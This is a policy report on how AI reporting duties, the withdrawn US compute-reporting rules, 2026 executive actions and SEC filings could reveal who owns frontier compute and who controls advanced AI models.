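# Disclosure mandates that could supply data on AI control and deployment

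## What reporting duties are and what they could reveal about AI

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to an authority or the public, on a schedule or after an event. The United States has relied on such duties since the 1930s, when Congress responded to the stock market crash of 1929 by requiring publicly traded companies to report their finances in a standard format every quarter and every year. Later laws required similar reports on banks' home lending and factories' toxic emissions. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) identifies five traits that such systems share: companies must take part, they use a standard format, the public sees their names, they report at regular intervals, and the main purpose is to reduce some risk.

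Developers of advanced AI have much weaker reporting duties. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that, as of September 2026, no general US law required them to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. State laws in California, New York and Illinois and the European Union's AI Act fill part of this gap. New federal disclosure rules are still proposals. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports on a Senate measure that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation that covers the use of AI to build new models.

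Companies publish a good deal voluntarily, but they can stop. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose and found an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall may come from changes to the questions and the addition of new companies. A clearer example is the developer AI21 Labs, which published the amount of computation behind its model in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

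For reporting duties, "control" of AI means who owns AI systems and who gives them orders. Engineers often use the word for the methods that restrain a model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. One danger they list is that a few people gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. This could happen if one AI project pulls far ahead of the rest, or if a handful of people inside a leading project keep its best systems to themselves. Data on both would be useful even to people who don't accept the coup scenario. A competition regulator, for example, would want much of the same information.

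### Compute, FLOP, frontier models and internal deployment

Compute is the hardware and processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a cluster of chips in FLOP per second.

Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. The research organisation Epoch AI converts chip counts into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides each chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

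In ordinary usage, frontier models are the most capable foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and compute to build and can power many applications. Which models count as frontier in this sense changes with every new release. The three state laws instead use a fixed threshold. They define a frontier model as a broadly trained model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). That threshold is about 170 times the figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP that AI21 Labs published and then withheld.

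Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, but definitions differ on whether this covers models that outsiders can also use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, count only systems available exclusively within the developing organisation. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include models available to outsiders if the company also uses them for sensitive tasks such as AI research or generating training data. The wider definition suits tracking better because, under the narrow one, a company could remove a model from the category by selling access to it, even if its own staff kept using it as before.

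### Four blind spots

Someone watching for concentrated power would first want to know how much frontier compute each company or state owns, how those shares change each quarter, and who actually uses the machines. The closest available data are estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter. The five companies' combined share rose from an estimated 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI bases these figures on remarks on earnings calls, analysts' estimates and press reports.

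It is harder to find out who uses AI chips than who owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while Google DeepMind shares its parent's chips with Google's cloud customers and products. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind between 1 million and 2.5 million, so outsiders can't be sure which had more. Financial markets don't resolve this uncertainty, because investors can value Google without knowing how it divides chips between its laboratory and its search engine.

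The second blind spot is internal deployment. Outsiders would want to know which unannounced models exist, how far they surpass the public versions, what staff use them for and how many people have access. Once a model is released, users report problems, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals study it. Kwon and Casper point out that when a model runs only in-house, information gets out only if the company chooses to share it. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Charnock and colleagues cite the heavy use Anthropic's own staff made of its Mythos model before the company had finished building it, which outsiders know about only because Anthropic chose to publish it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that without visibility into internal deployment, a developer could train and release a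 catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

Third, disclosure of government contracts would show which agencies depend on which developers, for what work and at what price. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and checking whether a government follows that advice requires a list of its suppliers. Existing contract records describe AI badly. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) gives the example of the Pentagon's request for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, which includes a lot of hardware that is not AI and leaves out AI inside other weapons, surveillance tools and office software. Some developers also reach the government through other suppliers. The US military has used Anthropic's model through systems belonging to Palantir and Amazon, so a search for contracts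 in Anthropic's name could miss the connection. Press coverage tends to focus on large awards, so it is little help in tracking smaller ones.

Classified programmes are the hardest of the four. Secrecy law keeps officials and suppliers from saying whether a programme exists, which agency runs it, whose model it uses, or whether anyone outside the executive branch has heard about it, so investors and reporters cannot count on learning even these basic facts. Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon keeps its AI inventories secret and that its intelligence arms may classify some or all of their AI spending. The department has certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for its classified systems, so this gap in public knowledge already includes frontier models.

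Just Security's *The Double Black Box* describes the result as one opaque box inside another. Users cannot follow the AI systems' reasoning, and Congress and the courts already struggle to oversee the decisions in which those systems are used. As a partial remedy, *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register of every programme that deploys frontier systems. The content of each record could be classified but its existence could not, so outsiders could at least count the programmes. Security agencies might not accept even a count, since the number and timing of new programmes can be sensitive.

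### The six pieces of a reporting duty

Every reporting duty has the same basic parts, and a weakness in one can undermine the others. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) list five design features common to disclosure policies: a purpose, a set of disclosers, a scope, a format and an enforcement mechanism. For AI, it helps to divide the subject slightly differently, into six questions.

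Reporting duties can leave out important sources of the activity they track. Early US rules on toxic releases, for example, exempted power plants and mines, although both released significant amounts of toxic chemicals.

A date or an event can trigger a filing. US securities rules give a public company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after it decides the incident is material to investors. Merken and Scarcella note that a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose anything if there is no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm.

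A filing's content includes the facts reported, the units and the method of measurement. Factories reported toxic releases in pounds, without accounting for how poisonous each chemical was, and they could choose among estimating techniques. Fung and colleagues found that changing techniques sometimes caused a sudden drop in reported pollution without a matching drop in actual pollution.

An agency that receives these reports needs secure systems, technical staff, legal authority to act and some independence from the filers. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) name all four in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* and add that governments will have to build much of this capacity.

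The agency that receives a filing may publish it, share it with a few approved people or keep it confidential. For an outside researcher, the question of who may read the filing can matter more than all the other questions about a reporting duty combined.

A fine for a false or missing filing does little if nobody checks. The toxic release rules carried penalties of $25,000 per violation but included no systematic audit of the figures.

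An invented example shows why each part of a reporting duty matters. A country has three AI companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and the law requires each to publish its compute every quarter. In the first quarter, Alder has 400,000 H100-equivalents and the other two have 300,000 each. In the second, Alder has 700,000, Birch has sold some and is down to 200,000, and Cedar is unchanged. Anyone can work out from these figures that Alder's share of the total has risen from 40% to 58%.

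If the same law required companies to file only after a serious accident, and no accident happened, Alder's jump would go unrecorded. If companies filed every quarter but the public could see only the national total, outsiders would see it rise from 1 million to 1.2 million. The total would have risen by the same amount if all three companies had grown by 20% and Alder's share had stayed at 40%, so only the agency could tell the two cases apart.

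### Six tests for tracking

A reporting duty can be good law and still produce nothing that an outsider could use to track power over time. Six tests distinguish the useful duties from the rest.

| Test | What a useful duty requires | How a duty can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every firm with a significant share files | The largest owner falls outside the legal definition |
| Regular schedule | Filings arrive on fixed dates, eventful or not | Filings follow accidents, so quiet years leave no data |
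| Comparable units | All filers count the same thing in the same way | One firm gives chips, another megawatts |
| Named entities | Each figure belongs to an identified company or agency | Only an industry total appears |
| Access for outsiders | Researchers, journalists or legislators can read the figures | The filing never leaves the agency |
| Checkability | Someone can compare the figure with separate evidence | The filer's word is the only source |

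The tests are not equally important. A duty that fails the test of outside access may still be useful to a regulator. Poor coverage is a problem for every reader, because if the largest owner does not file, the calculated shares of all the other owners will be too high.

The history of financial reporting suggests that comparable units are hard to establish. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had authority over accounting standards from 1934, but Fung and colleagues date the first authoritative mechanism for setting uniform standards to about 40 years later. Until 1963, companies did not have to disclose which accounting policies they used. AI compute has no settled reporting unit yet, and H100-equivalents are one research group's convention.

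*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) draws on research arguing that AI disclosure rules may be inexpensive to adopt and still give consumers no protection they can act on.

### Why a safety report may say little about power

Most existing and proposed AI reporting duties aim to prevent accidents and misuse, and that purpose shapes all six pieces. Suppose a company builds a model that passes every safety test and allows only twelve executives to use it. A report that covers only hazards and safeguards could show no problems with that model, yet it would omit the restriction on who can use it, which is what matters most to anyone worried about concentrated power.

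The purpose of a reporting duty also affects whom it covers. A threshold based on training operations covers whoever trained a large model, but not a cloud company that owns a million chips and rents them to others, even though that company may decide who gets to train the next one. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to decide what outcome they want before choosing a threshold. A threshold for tracking ownership would have to be based on hardware.

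Safety reports can still provide information about power if they include the right questions. Kolt and colleagues' reporting scheme is mostly about hazards, incidents and safeguards, but it also covers the compute behind current and upcoming training runs, the fields in which a model is used, and usage statistics. Those items go only to government, so the scheme would inform officials but not outsiders. Charnock and colleagues include a question about roughly how many employees can use a company's internal models and how senior those employees are. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, required developers to tell the federal government who owned and possessed the weights of their largest models, the files of numbers needed to run them.

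## The withdrawn US compute-reporting rules and what replaced them

From October 2023 to January 2025, the US government was building a system for companies to report their largest AI models and computing clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), started this work. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, to disclose their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The Secretary also had to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The cluster requirement was more promising for tracking ownership because it was based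 on hardware.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to compel private companies to report. Section 705 of the Act lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether US industry can support the country's defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency for export controls and industrial surveys, already used that power to ask other industries about their production, supply chains and finances. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed to make the reports quarterly.

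### How the quarterly reports would have worked

The proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024), would have required a company to file if it conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that the three state laws use. A company would also have had to file if it acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second between the machines. Companies planning to do either within six months would have had to file too. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and BIS intended to cover them in a separate survey.

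Companies first had to email a notice to BIS, due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Each notice covered the next six months, so the April one had to include everything the company planned to do before 15 October. BIS would then send questions, and the company had 30 days to answer them. It had 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to respond to requests for clarification.

After its first filing, a company with nothing new to report had to say so every quarter, and it could stop only after seven consecutive confirmations. This is useful to anyone tracking the industry, because a missing report can otherwise mean either that nothing happened or that the company failed to file.

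The proposed regulation required BIS to ask about four subjects: training activities and how the company protected them, who owned and possessed the model's weights, the results of red-team tests (structured attempts to find a system's flaws), and other matters of safety or national security. The three specific subjects all concern models. The order had demanded the location and computing power of each cluster, but the regulation did not require BIS to ask about either, though it could have because the list was open-ended. Without that information, a cluster just above the threshold and one ten times larger could have produced the same notice, so nobody could have used the notices to calculate shares of computing power.

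The notices would also have recorded purchases better than holdings, because under the regulation's text, selling a cluster or shutting one down would not have triggered a notice. Adding up several years of notices could therefore have overstated what a company still owned. BIS's explanation of the proposal does refer to "additions, updates, or changes" since a company's last report, which might have included sales.

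BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at the time, and it estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had filed, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or roughly eight working weeks for one employee. This is a small burden for companies that can afford clusters of this size. BIS expected the number of filers to grow as the technology advanced, though it could limit that growth by raising the thresholds.

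The public would not have seen the filings, because the Defense Production Act prohibits publication of confidential survey responses unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. The proposal therefore failed on outside access, although it did well on regular reporting and on identifying each filer to the agency.

To check what companies report, Section 705 allows the government to inspect books, records and premises and to take sworn testimony. These powers go far beyond those in most disclosure laws, but BIS proposed no schedule of inspections. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the think tank IAPS recommended a voluntary channel through which company staff and third parties could report directly to BIS.

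### Which owners would have been visible

The cluster threshold is easier to picture in chips. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster of 10^20 operations per second contains about 100,000 of them:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5 chips

Chips rarely reach their peak speed in training, partly because they spend time waiting for data from one another. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. The time it needs for a training run of 10^26 operations is then:

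10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A cluster at the reporting threshold could complete a reportable training run in about a month. A cluster half that size would take 58 days and fall below the cluster threshold, but its user would still have to report the training run.

The count of 100,000 chips holds only for one type of chip and one way of measuring its speed. About 43,000 of Google's faster TPUv7 chips would be enough to reach the threshold. The H100's peak speed roughly doubles when it works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The proposal did not specify which format to use, so two companies with identical hardware could have reached different conclusions about whether they had to file.

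The invented cases below show how the triggers would have applied to different owners and users.

| Case | What BIS would have learned |
|---|---|
| A company builds one linked cluster of 120,000 H100s | That the company has a cluster above the threshold |
| A company spreads 600,000 H100s over ten separate sites | Nothing, unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| A laboratory rents 150,000 H100s in a cloud company's cluster | That the cloud company has the cluster and, if the laboratory does a large enough training run, that the run took place |
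| A company uses 90,000 H100s to run finished models for customers | Nothing |

The company with ten sites owns five times as many chips as the company with a single cluster, yet only the single-cluster company files a cluster notice. Fast links between sites might have changed this, because the proposal counted machines connected indirectly through other machines. But the proposal referred to "data center networking", and it is debatable whether that includes a cable between two cities.

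Rented capacity is a bigger problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. The proposal did not define "possession", so it is unclear whether a company renting a cluster would have had to report it. BIS might have received one notice from a cloud company about its hardware and another from a laboratory about its training run, without being able to link the two unless it asked.

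Running a finished model (inference) triggered no report at any scale. A very large cluster used only for inference would still have required a report if it was fast enough for training, but the required questions did not cover how owners divided their chips between training and inference.

The proposal would have worked much better for unannounced models, because the training run triggered reporting whether or not the model was released. A developer that kept its best model for its own staff would have had to report the run, in many cases before it began, and then tell BIS who held the weights. BIS would have known that the model existed, though not necessarily what the staff used it for.

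The reporting duty did not cover most foreign owners. It applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to entities organised under US law and their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It did not cover a foreign government's cluster on its own territory, so even complete filings could not have shown any company's share of world compute.

### How the duties ended

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. BIS had not finalised the quarterly rule by then and did not finalise it afterwards. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists only the 2024 proposal, with no final rule or notice of withdrawal. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, also lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. BIS seems to have abandoned the rule without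 formally withdrawing it. The proposal cited the revoked order as part of its legal authority, so BIS could not have finalised it as written.

The AI Diffusion Rule, a different source of data on compute, lasted only slightly longer. BIS published it on 15 January 2025 to set worldwide licensing terms for exports of advanced chips. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen allied countries faced almost no restrictions, most other countries had caps on chip imports, and countries under US arms embargoes could not buy the chips. A data-centre company could exceed a cap if it met security standards and agreed to what the law firm calls "stringent reporting rules".

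Another condition might have produced more useful figures. Allied-country companies with permission to build above the caps had to keep 75% of their AI computing power in the allied countries. To check compliance, BIS would have needed to know how much compute each company had and where it was located, which is close to the ownership data that outsiders lack. But the filings would have gone to BIS, and only companies that wanted to expand abroad had a reason to accept the terms.

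The Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, which BIS called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March. According to the government's regulatory agenda, that final rule would have rescinded parts of the Diffusion Rule and set up a simpler framework.

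BIS had submitted the withdrawn plan as a final rule, but a US official cited by Tom's Hardware said it was never more than an early draft. The plan would have tied export licences to the buyer's planned computing capacity, with the lowest tier covering up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. An applicant would presumably have had to disclose its plans to get a licence. A former official told Freifeld (2026), a Reuters reporter, that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to lead in AI while protecting national security.

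Order 14110 also included a plan to identify cloud customers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75* records that the order imposed record-keeping and reporting requirements for foreigners who use US cloud services, including to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, under emergency powers rather than the Defense Production Act. The rules would have linked some customers to the machines they used, which the cluster notices could not do. But they covered only foreign customers, so they would not have applied to an American laboratory that rented from an American cloud company. The sections on AI training lapsed when the order was revoked.

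### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, objected to the order's use of the Defense Production Act. It pointed out that the Act is a Cold War law about national defence, while worries about discrimination and job losses had helped to motivate the order. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also examined the Act's scope, along with constitutional questions about compelled disclosure. A president generally cannot create a duty for private companies without authority from Congress or the Constitution, so if the Act did not extend to AI models, the order had little other legal basis.

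BIS answered in its proposal that AI was already part of the defence industry. Makers of aircraft and missile launchers use it to improve their equipment, and cybersecurity firms use it to detect attacks. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many US companies could build advanced models, and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for military use. It added that the country had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. BIS also relied on the Act, which defines national defence to include homeland security and treats the competitiveness of US industry as a defence concern.

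BIS's case is strongest for the cluster reports, because industrial surveys normally count who has the equipment to make an important product. Its case is weaker for a permanent duty to hand over safety-test results, which looks more like regulation than a study. The Act mentions requiring reports by regulation, but only where they are "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the Act, and critics could reply that supervising AI safety is not one of its purposes. President Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

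The survey power did not depend on the order. It comes from section 705, and a 2012 executive order delegated it to the Commerce Department. BIS also planned to use an existing clearance for its industrial surveys, so it would not need a new system. The main limitation is that section 705 is in the temporary part of the Act and lapses unless Congress renews it. While it is in force, an administration could use another survey to count large clusters without a new AI law, but it would have to keep individual answers confidential.

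### What the government receives in 2026

Without a federal reporting law for AI, the government mostly gets information through agreements with developers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes agreements by those three companies to provide early versions for capability and security tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had already made agreements with CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company.

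Testing a model shows what it can do, but not how much compute the developer controls or how many people inside the company use the model. A company can also decline to sign a testing agreement.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump added a second channel with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

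Order 14110 made models reportable based on published compute thresholds. Under the new order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. Outsiders can't tell which models meet the threshold. A company could double its compute without its models meeting the threshold, if they did no better on the test.

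The order also leaves a gap for internal deployment, because the 30-day window comes before a planned release and a model that a company intends to keep for its own staff has no release date. A developer may ask the government to assess a model still under development, but the order does not require it to. The Congressional Research Service warns of further gaps if major developers do not take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

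Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's suit for the framework's release, describes how the administration also used compulsion ten days after signing the order. On 12 June BIS sent Anthropic a directive based on export-control law, and within 90 minutes the company had suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had never before used that authority to control access to an AI model. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for unnamed organisations that agencies had approved as trusted partners, and BIS lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted.

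Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Order 14409 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but the argument is plausible because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products within 90 minutes has a strong reason to cooperate. The framework is still a poor source of data, even if every major developer takes part under pressure, because none has a legal duty to submit the same facts in the same format every quarter, and the government can change what it asks for without telling anyone.

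### The government's refusal to release the framework

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that the framework was complete, but it would not disclose the contents. An official told Axios that the contents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and Forlini (2026) reported that several large technology companies went to Washington on 4 August to review the framework.

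Groups that rarely agree on regulation objected to the secrecy. In September, 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts but wanted it to publish the standards and procedures. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and if they are right, the policy could strengthen the powerful AI companies it is meant to oversee.

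Protect Democracy had requested the documents in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records with some exceptions. It sued on 1 September, and the government then released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was surprised by how quickly the government responded but found that the pages revealed very little. Protect Democracy narrowed its request later that month. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

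On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records, which total 60 pages, and provided an index of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index. One record is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order that the government identified as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 are emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release.

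The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies to properly classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's comment in August. Perhaps the government classified the document later, or the official was speaking imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

According to the index, the 28 messages were withheld because the names of the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists, which companies submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director for national security purposes. Federal officials therefore hold at least some data on who gets the most advanced models first. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so they were not a single exchange during the dispute with Anthropic. A register of these partners, updated with each new model, would help show the public who has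 exclusive access to the best systems.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments concern internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling companies to police themselves.

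The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

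These dates will let outsiders check whether a company has kept some of its promises, such as announcing a timetable. But none of the dated commitments requires a company to report how much compute it owns, which models it uses internally or who has access to them. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are also not signatories, though by Epoch AI's estimate they are among the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

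## Finding who owns frontier compute from company accounts, power and export records

BIS never received the cluster notices it had proposed, so finding out who owns frontier compute means using records that companies file for other reasons. The most useful are filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which name the company, appear on a regular schedule and are free to read. However, they measure compute in dollars, which is their main weakness.

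### What companies must tell investors

Listed US companies file annual reports (Form 10-K) and quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) that show how much they spent on buildings and equipment and describe their large purchase commitments. Accounting rules also require them to disclose significant leases that they have signed but that have not started, which for AI companies are often for data centres still under construction. A supplier that gets at least 10% of its revenue from one customer must disclose the amount but can leave out the customer's name.

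| Filing | When it is due | What it can reveal about compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10-K and 10-Q | After each financial year and each of its first three quarters | Capital spending, leases, purchase commitments, large customers |
| S-1 (registration statement) | Before a company first sells shares to the public | The same, plus major contracts, risks and share classes |
| 8-K (current report) | Usually within four business days of a listed event | A new contract, if it is material and outside the ordinary course of business |
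| 13D and 13G | After an investor passes 5% of a class of voting shares | The investor's name and stake, and on a 13D its plans for the company |
| 13F | Within 45 days of the end of each quarter | The listed shares held by investment managers with at least $100 million of them |

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all of them concerned business deals and financial results, including commitments to buy cloud computing. The deals are the useful part for someone tracking compute. Strauss and colleagues count the filings' focus on business as a failing because they were looking for reports of AI risks.

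The reporting schedule could become less useful for tracking AI computing power, because President Trump has proposed that companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, it grows by about 35% between quarterly reports and 80% between half-yearly ones.

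### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's accounts first became public through its stock market listing in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and the company amended it on 2 and 10 November. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026).

The 2 November version put Anthropic's future commitments for compute and infrastructure at $895.4 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which make up about 31% of that total and are owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) adds Broadcom's equipment leases. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains when Anthropic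 can cancel.

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Anthropic can cover some of the rent with notes instead of cash |
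| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027 |
| Google and others (TPU chips) | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, 2028 to 2031 | Anthropic leaves this out of its table of commitments |

The $895.4 billion is a total of compute commitments, not a measure of how much compute Anthropic has. Only $69.8 billion of it falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. The 10 November version raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and Anthropic expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. The rest is for machines that mostly don't exist yet. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put $213.8 billion in a separate category because the arrangements depend on a supplier's financing, facilities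 or approvals, or because one side can end them.

Journalists also published very different totals within about a week. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) used the October version, in which Anthropic had left blank the totals in its commitments table. Rijo's $269 billion came from the same version but counted only the minimum payments to the three cloud companies. Anyone comparing Anthropic with another developer would have to check that both totals include the same kinds of obligation.

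A private company's deals can appear in a public company's filings if they are large enough for the public company to mention. Before Anthropic filed anything, SpaceX disclosed in its May 2026 registration statement a contract worth $1.25 billion a month for Anthropic to use its Colossus clusters, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. By October, the companies had two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

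The registration statement explains who controls Anthropic much more clearly than who owns its compute. Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each. Anthropic's strategic business partners hold most of the Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. The founders' company holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Neither the Class F share nor the trust's share carries any right to profits.

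This structure makes the ownership forms less informative. Forms 13D and 13G apply to voting shares, so nonvoting stakes do not trigger them, however valuable they are. Form 13F covers only listed securities, so it also leaves out Class N. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found a similar gap in the registration statement, where the sections on principal holders and related parties cover voting securities. Amazon's and Google's investments appear elsewhere in the statement, with ownership caps of 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, which each investor can waive.

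### From dollars to chips

The simplest way to estimate a company's chips is to divide what it spends on them by their price. Suppose a company reports $50 billion of capital spending in a year. It spends 50 to 70% of that on accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, and each installed chip costs $30,000 to $50,000. All these inputs are illustrative. The lowest and highest results are:

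$50 billion × 0.5 ÷ $50,000 = 500,000 chips

$50 billion × 0.7 ÷ $30,000 = about 1.2 million chips

The high estimate is more than twice the low one, even though both start from the same reported figure. Differences in chip speed widen the range further, from 500,000 H100-equivalents if the low estimate's chips were all H100s to about 2.7 million if the high estimate's chips were all as fast as Google's TPUv7.

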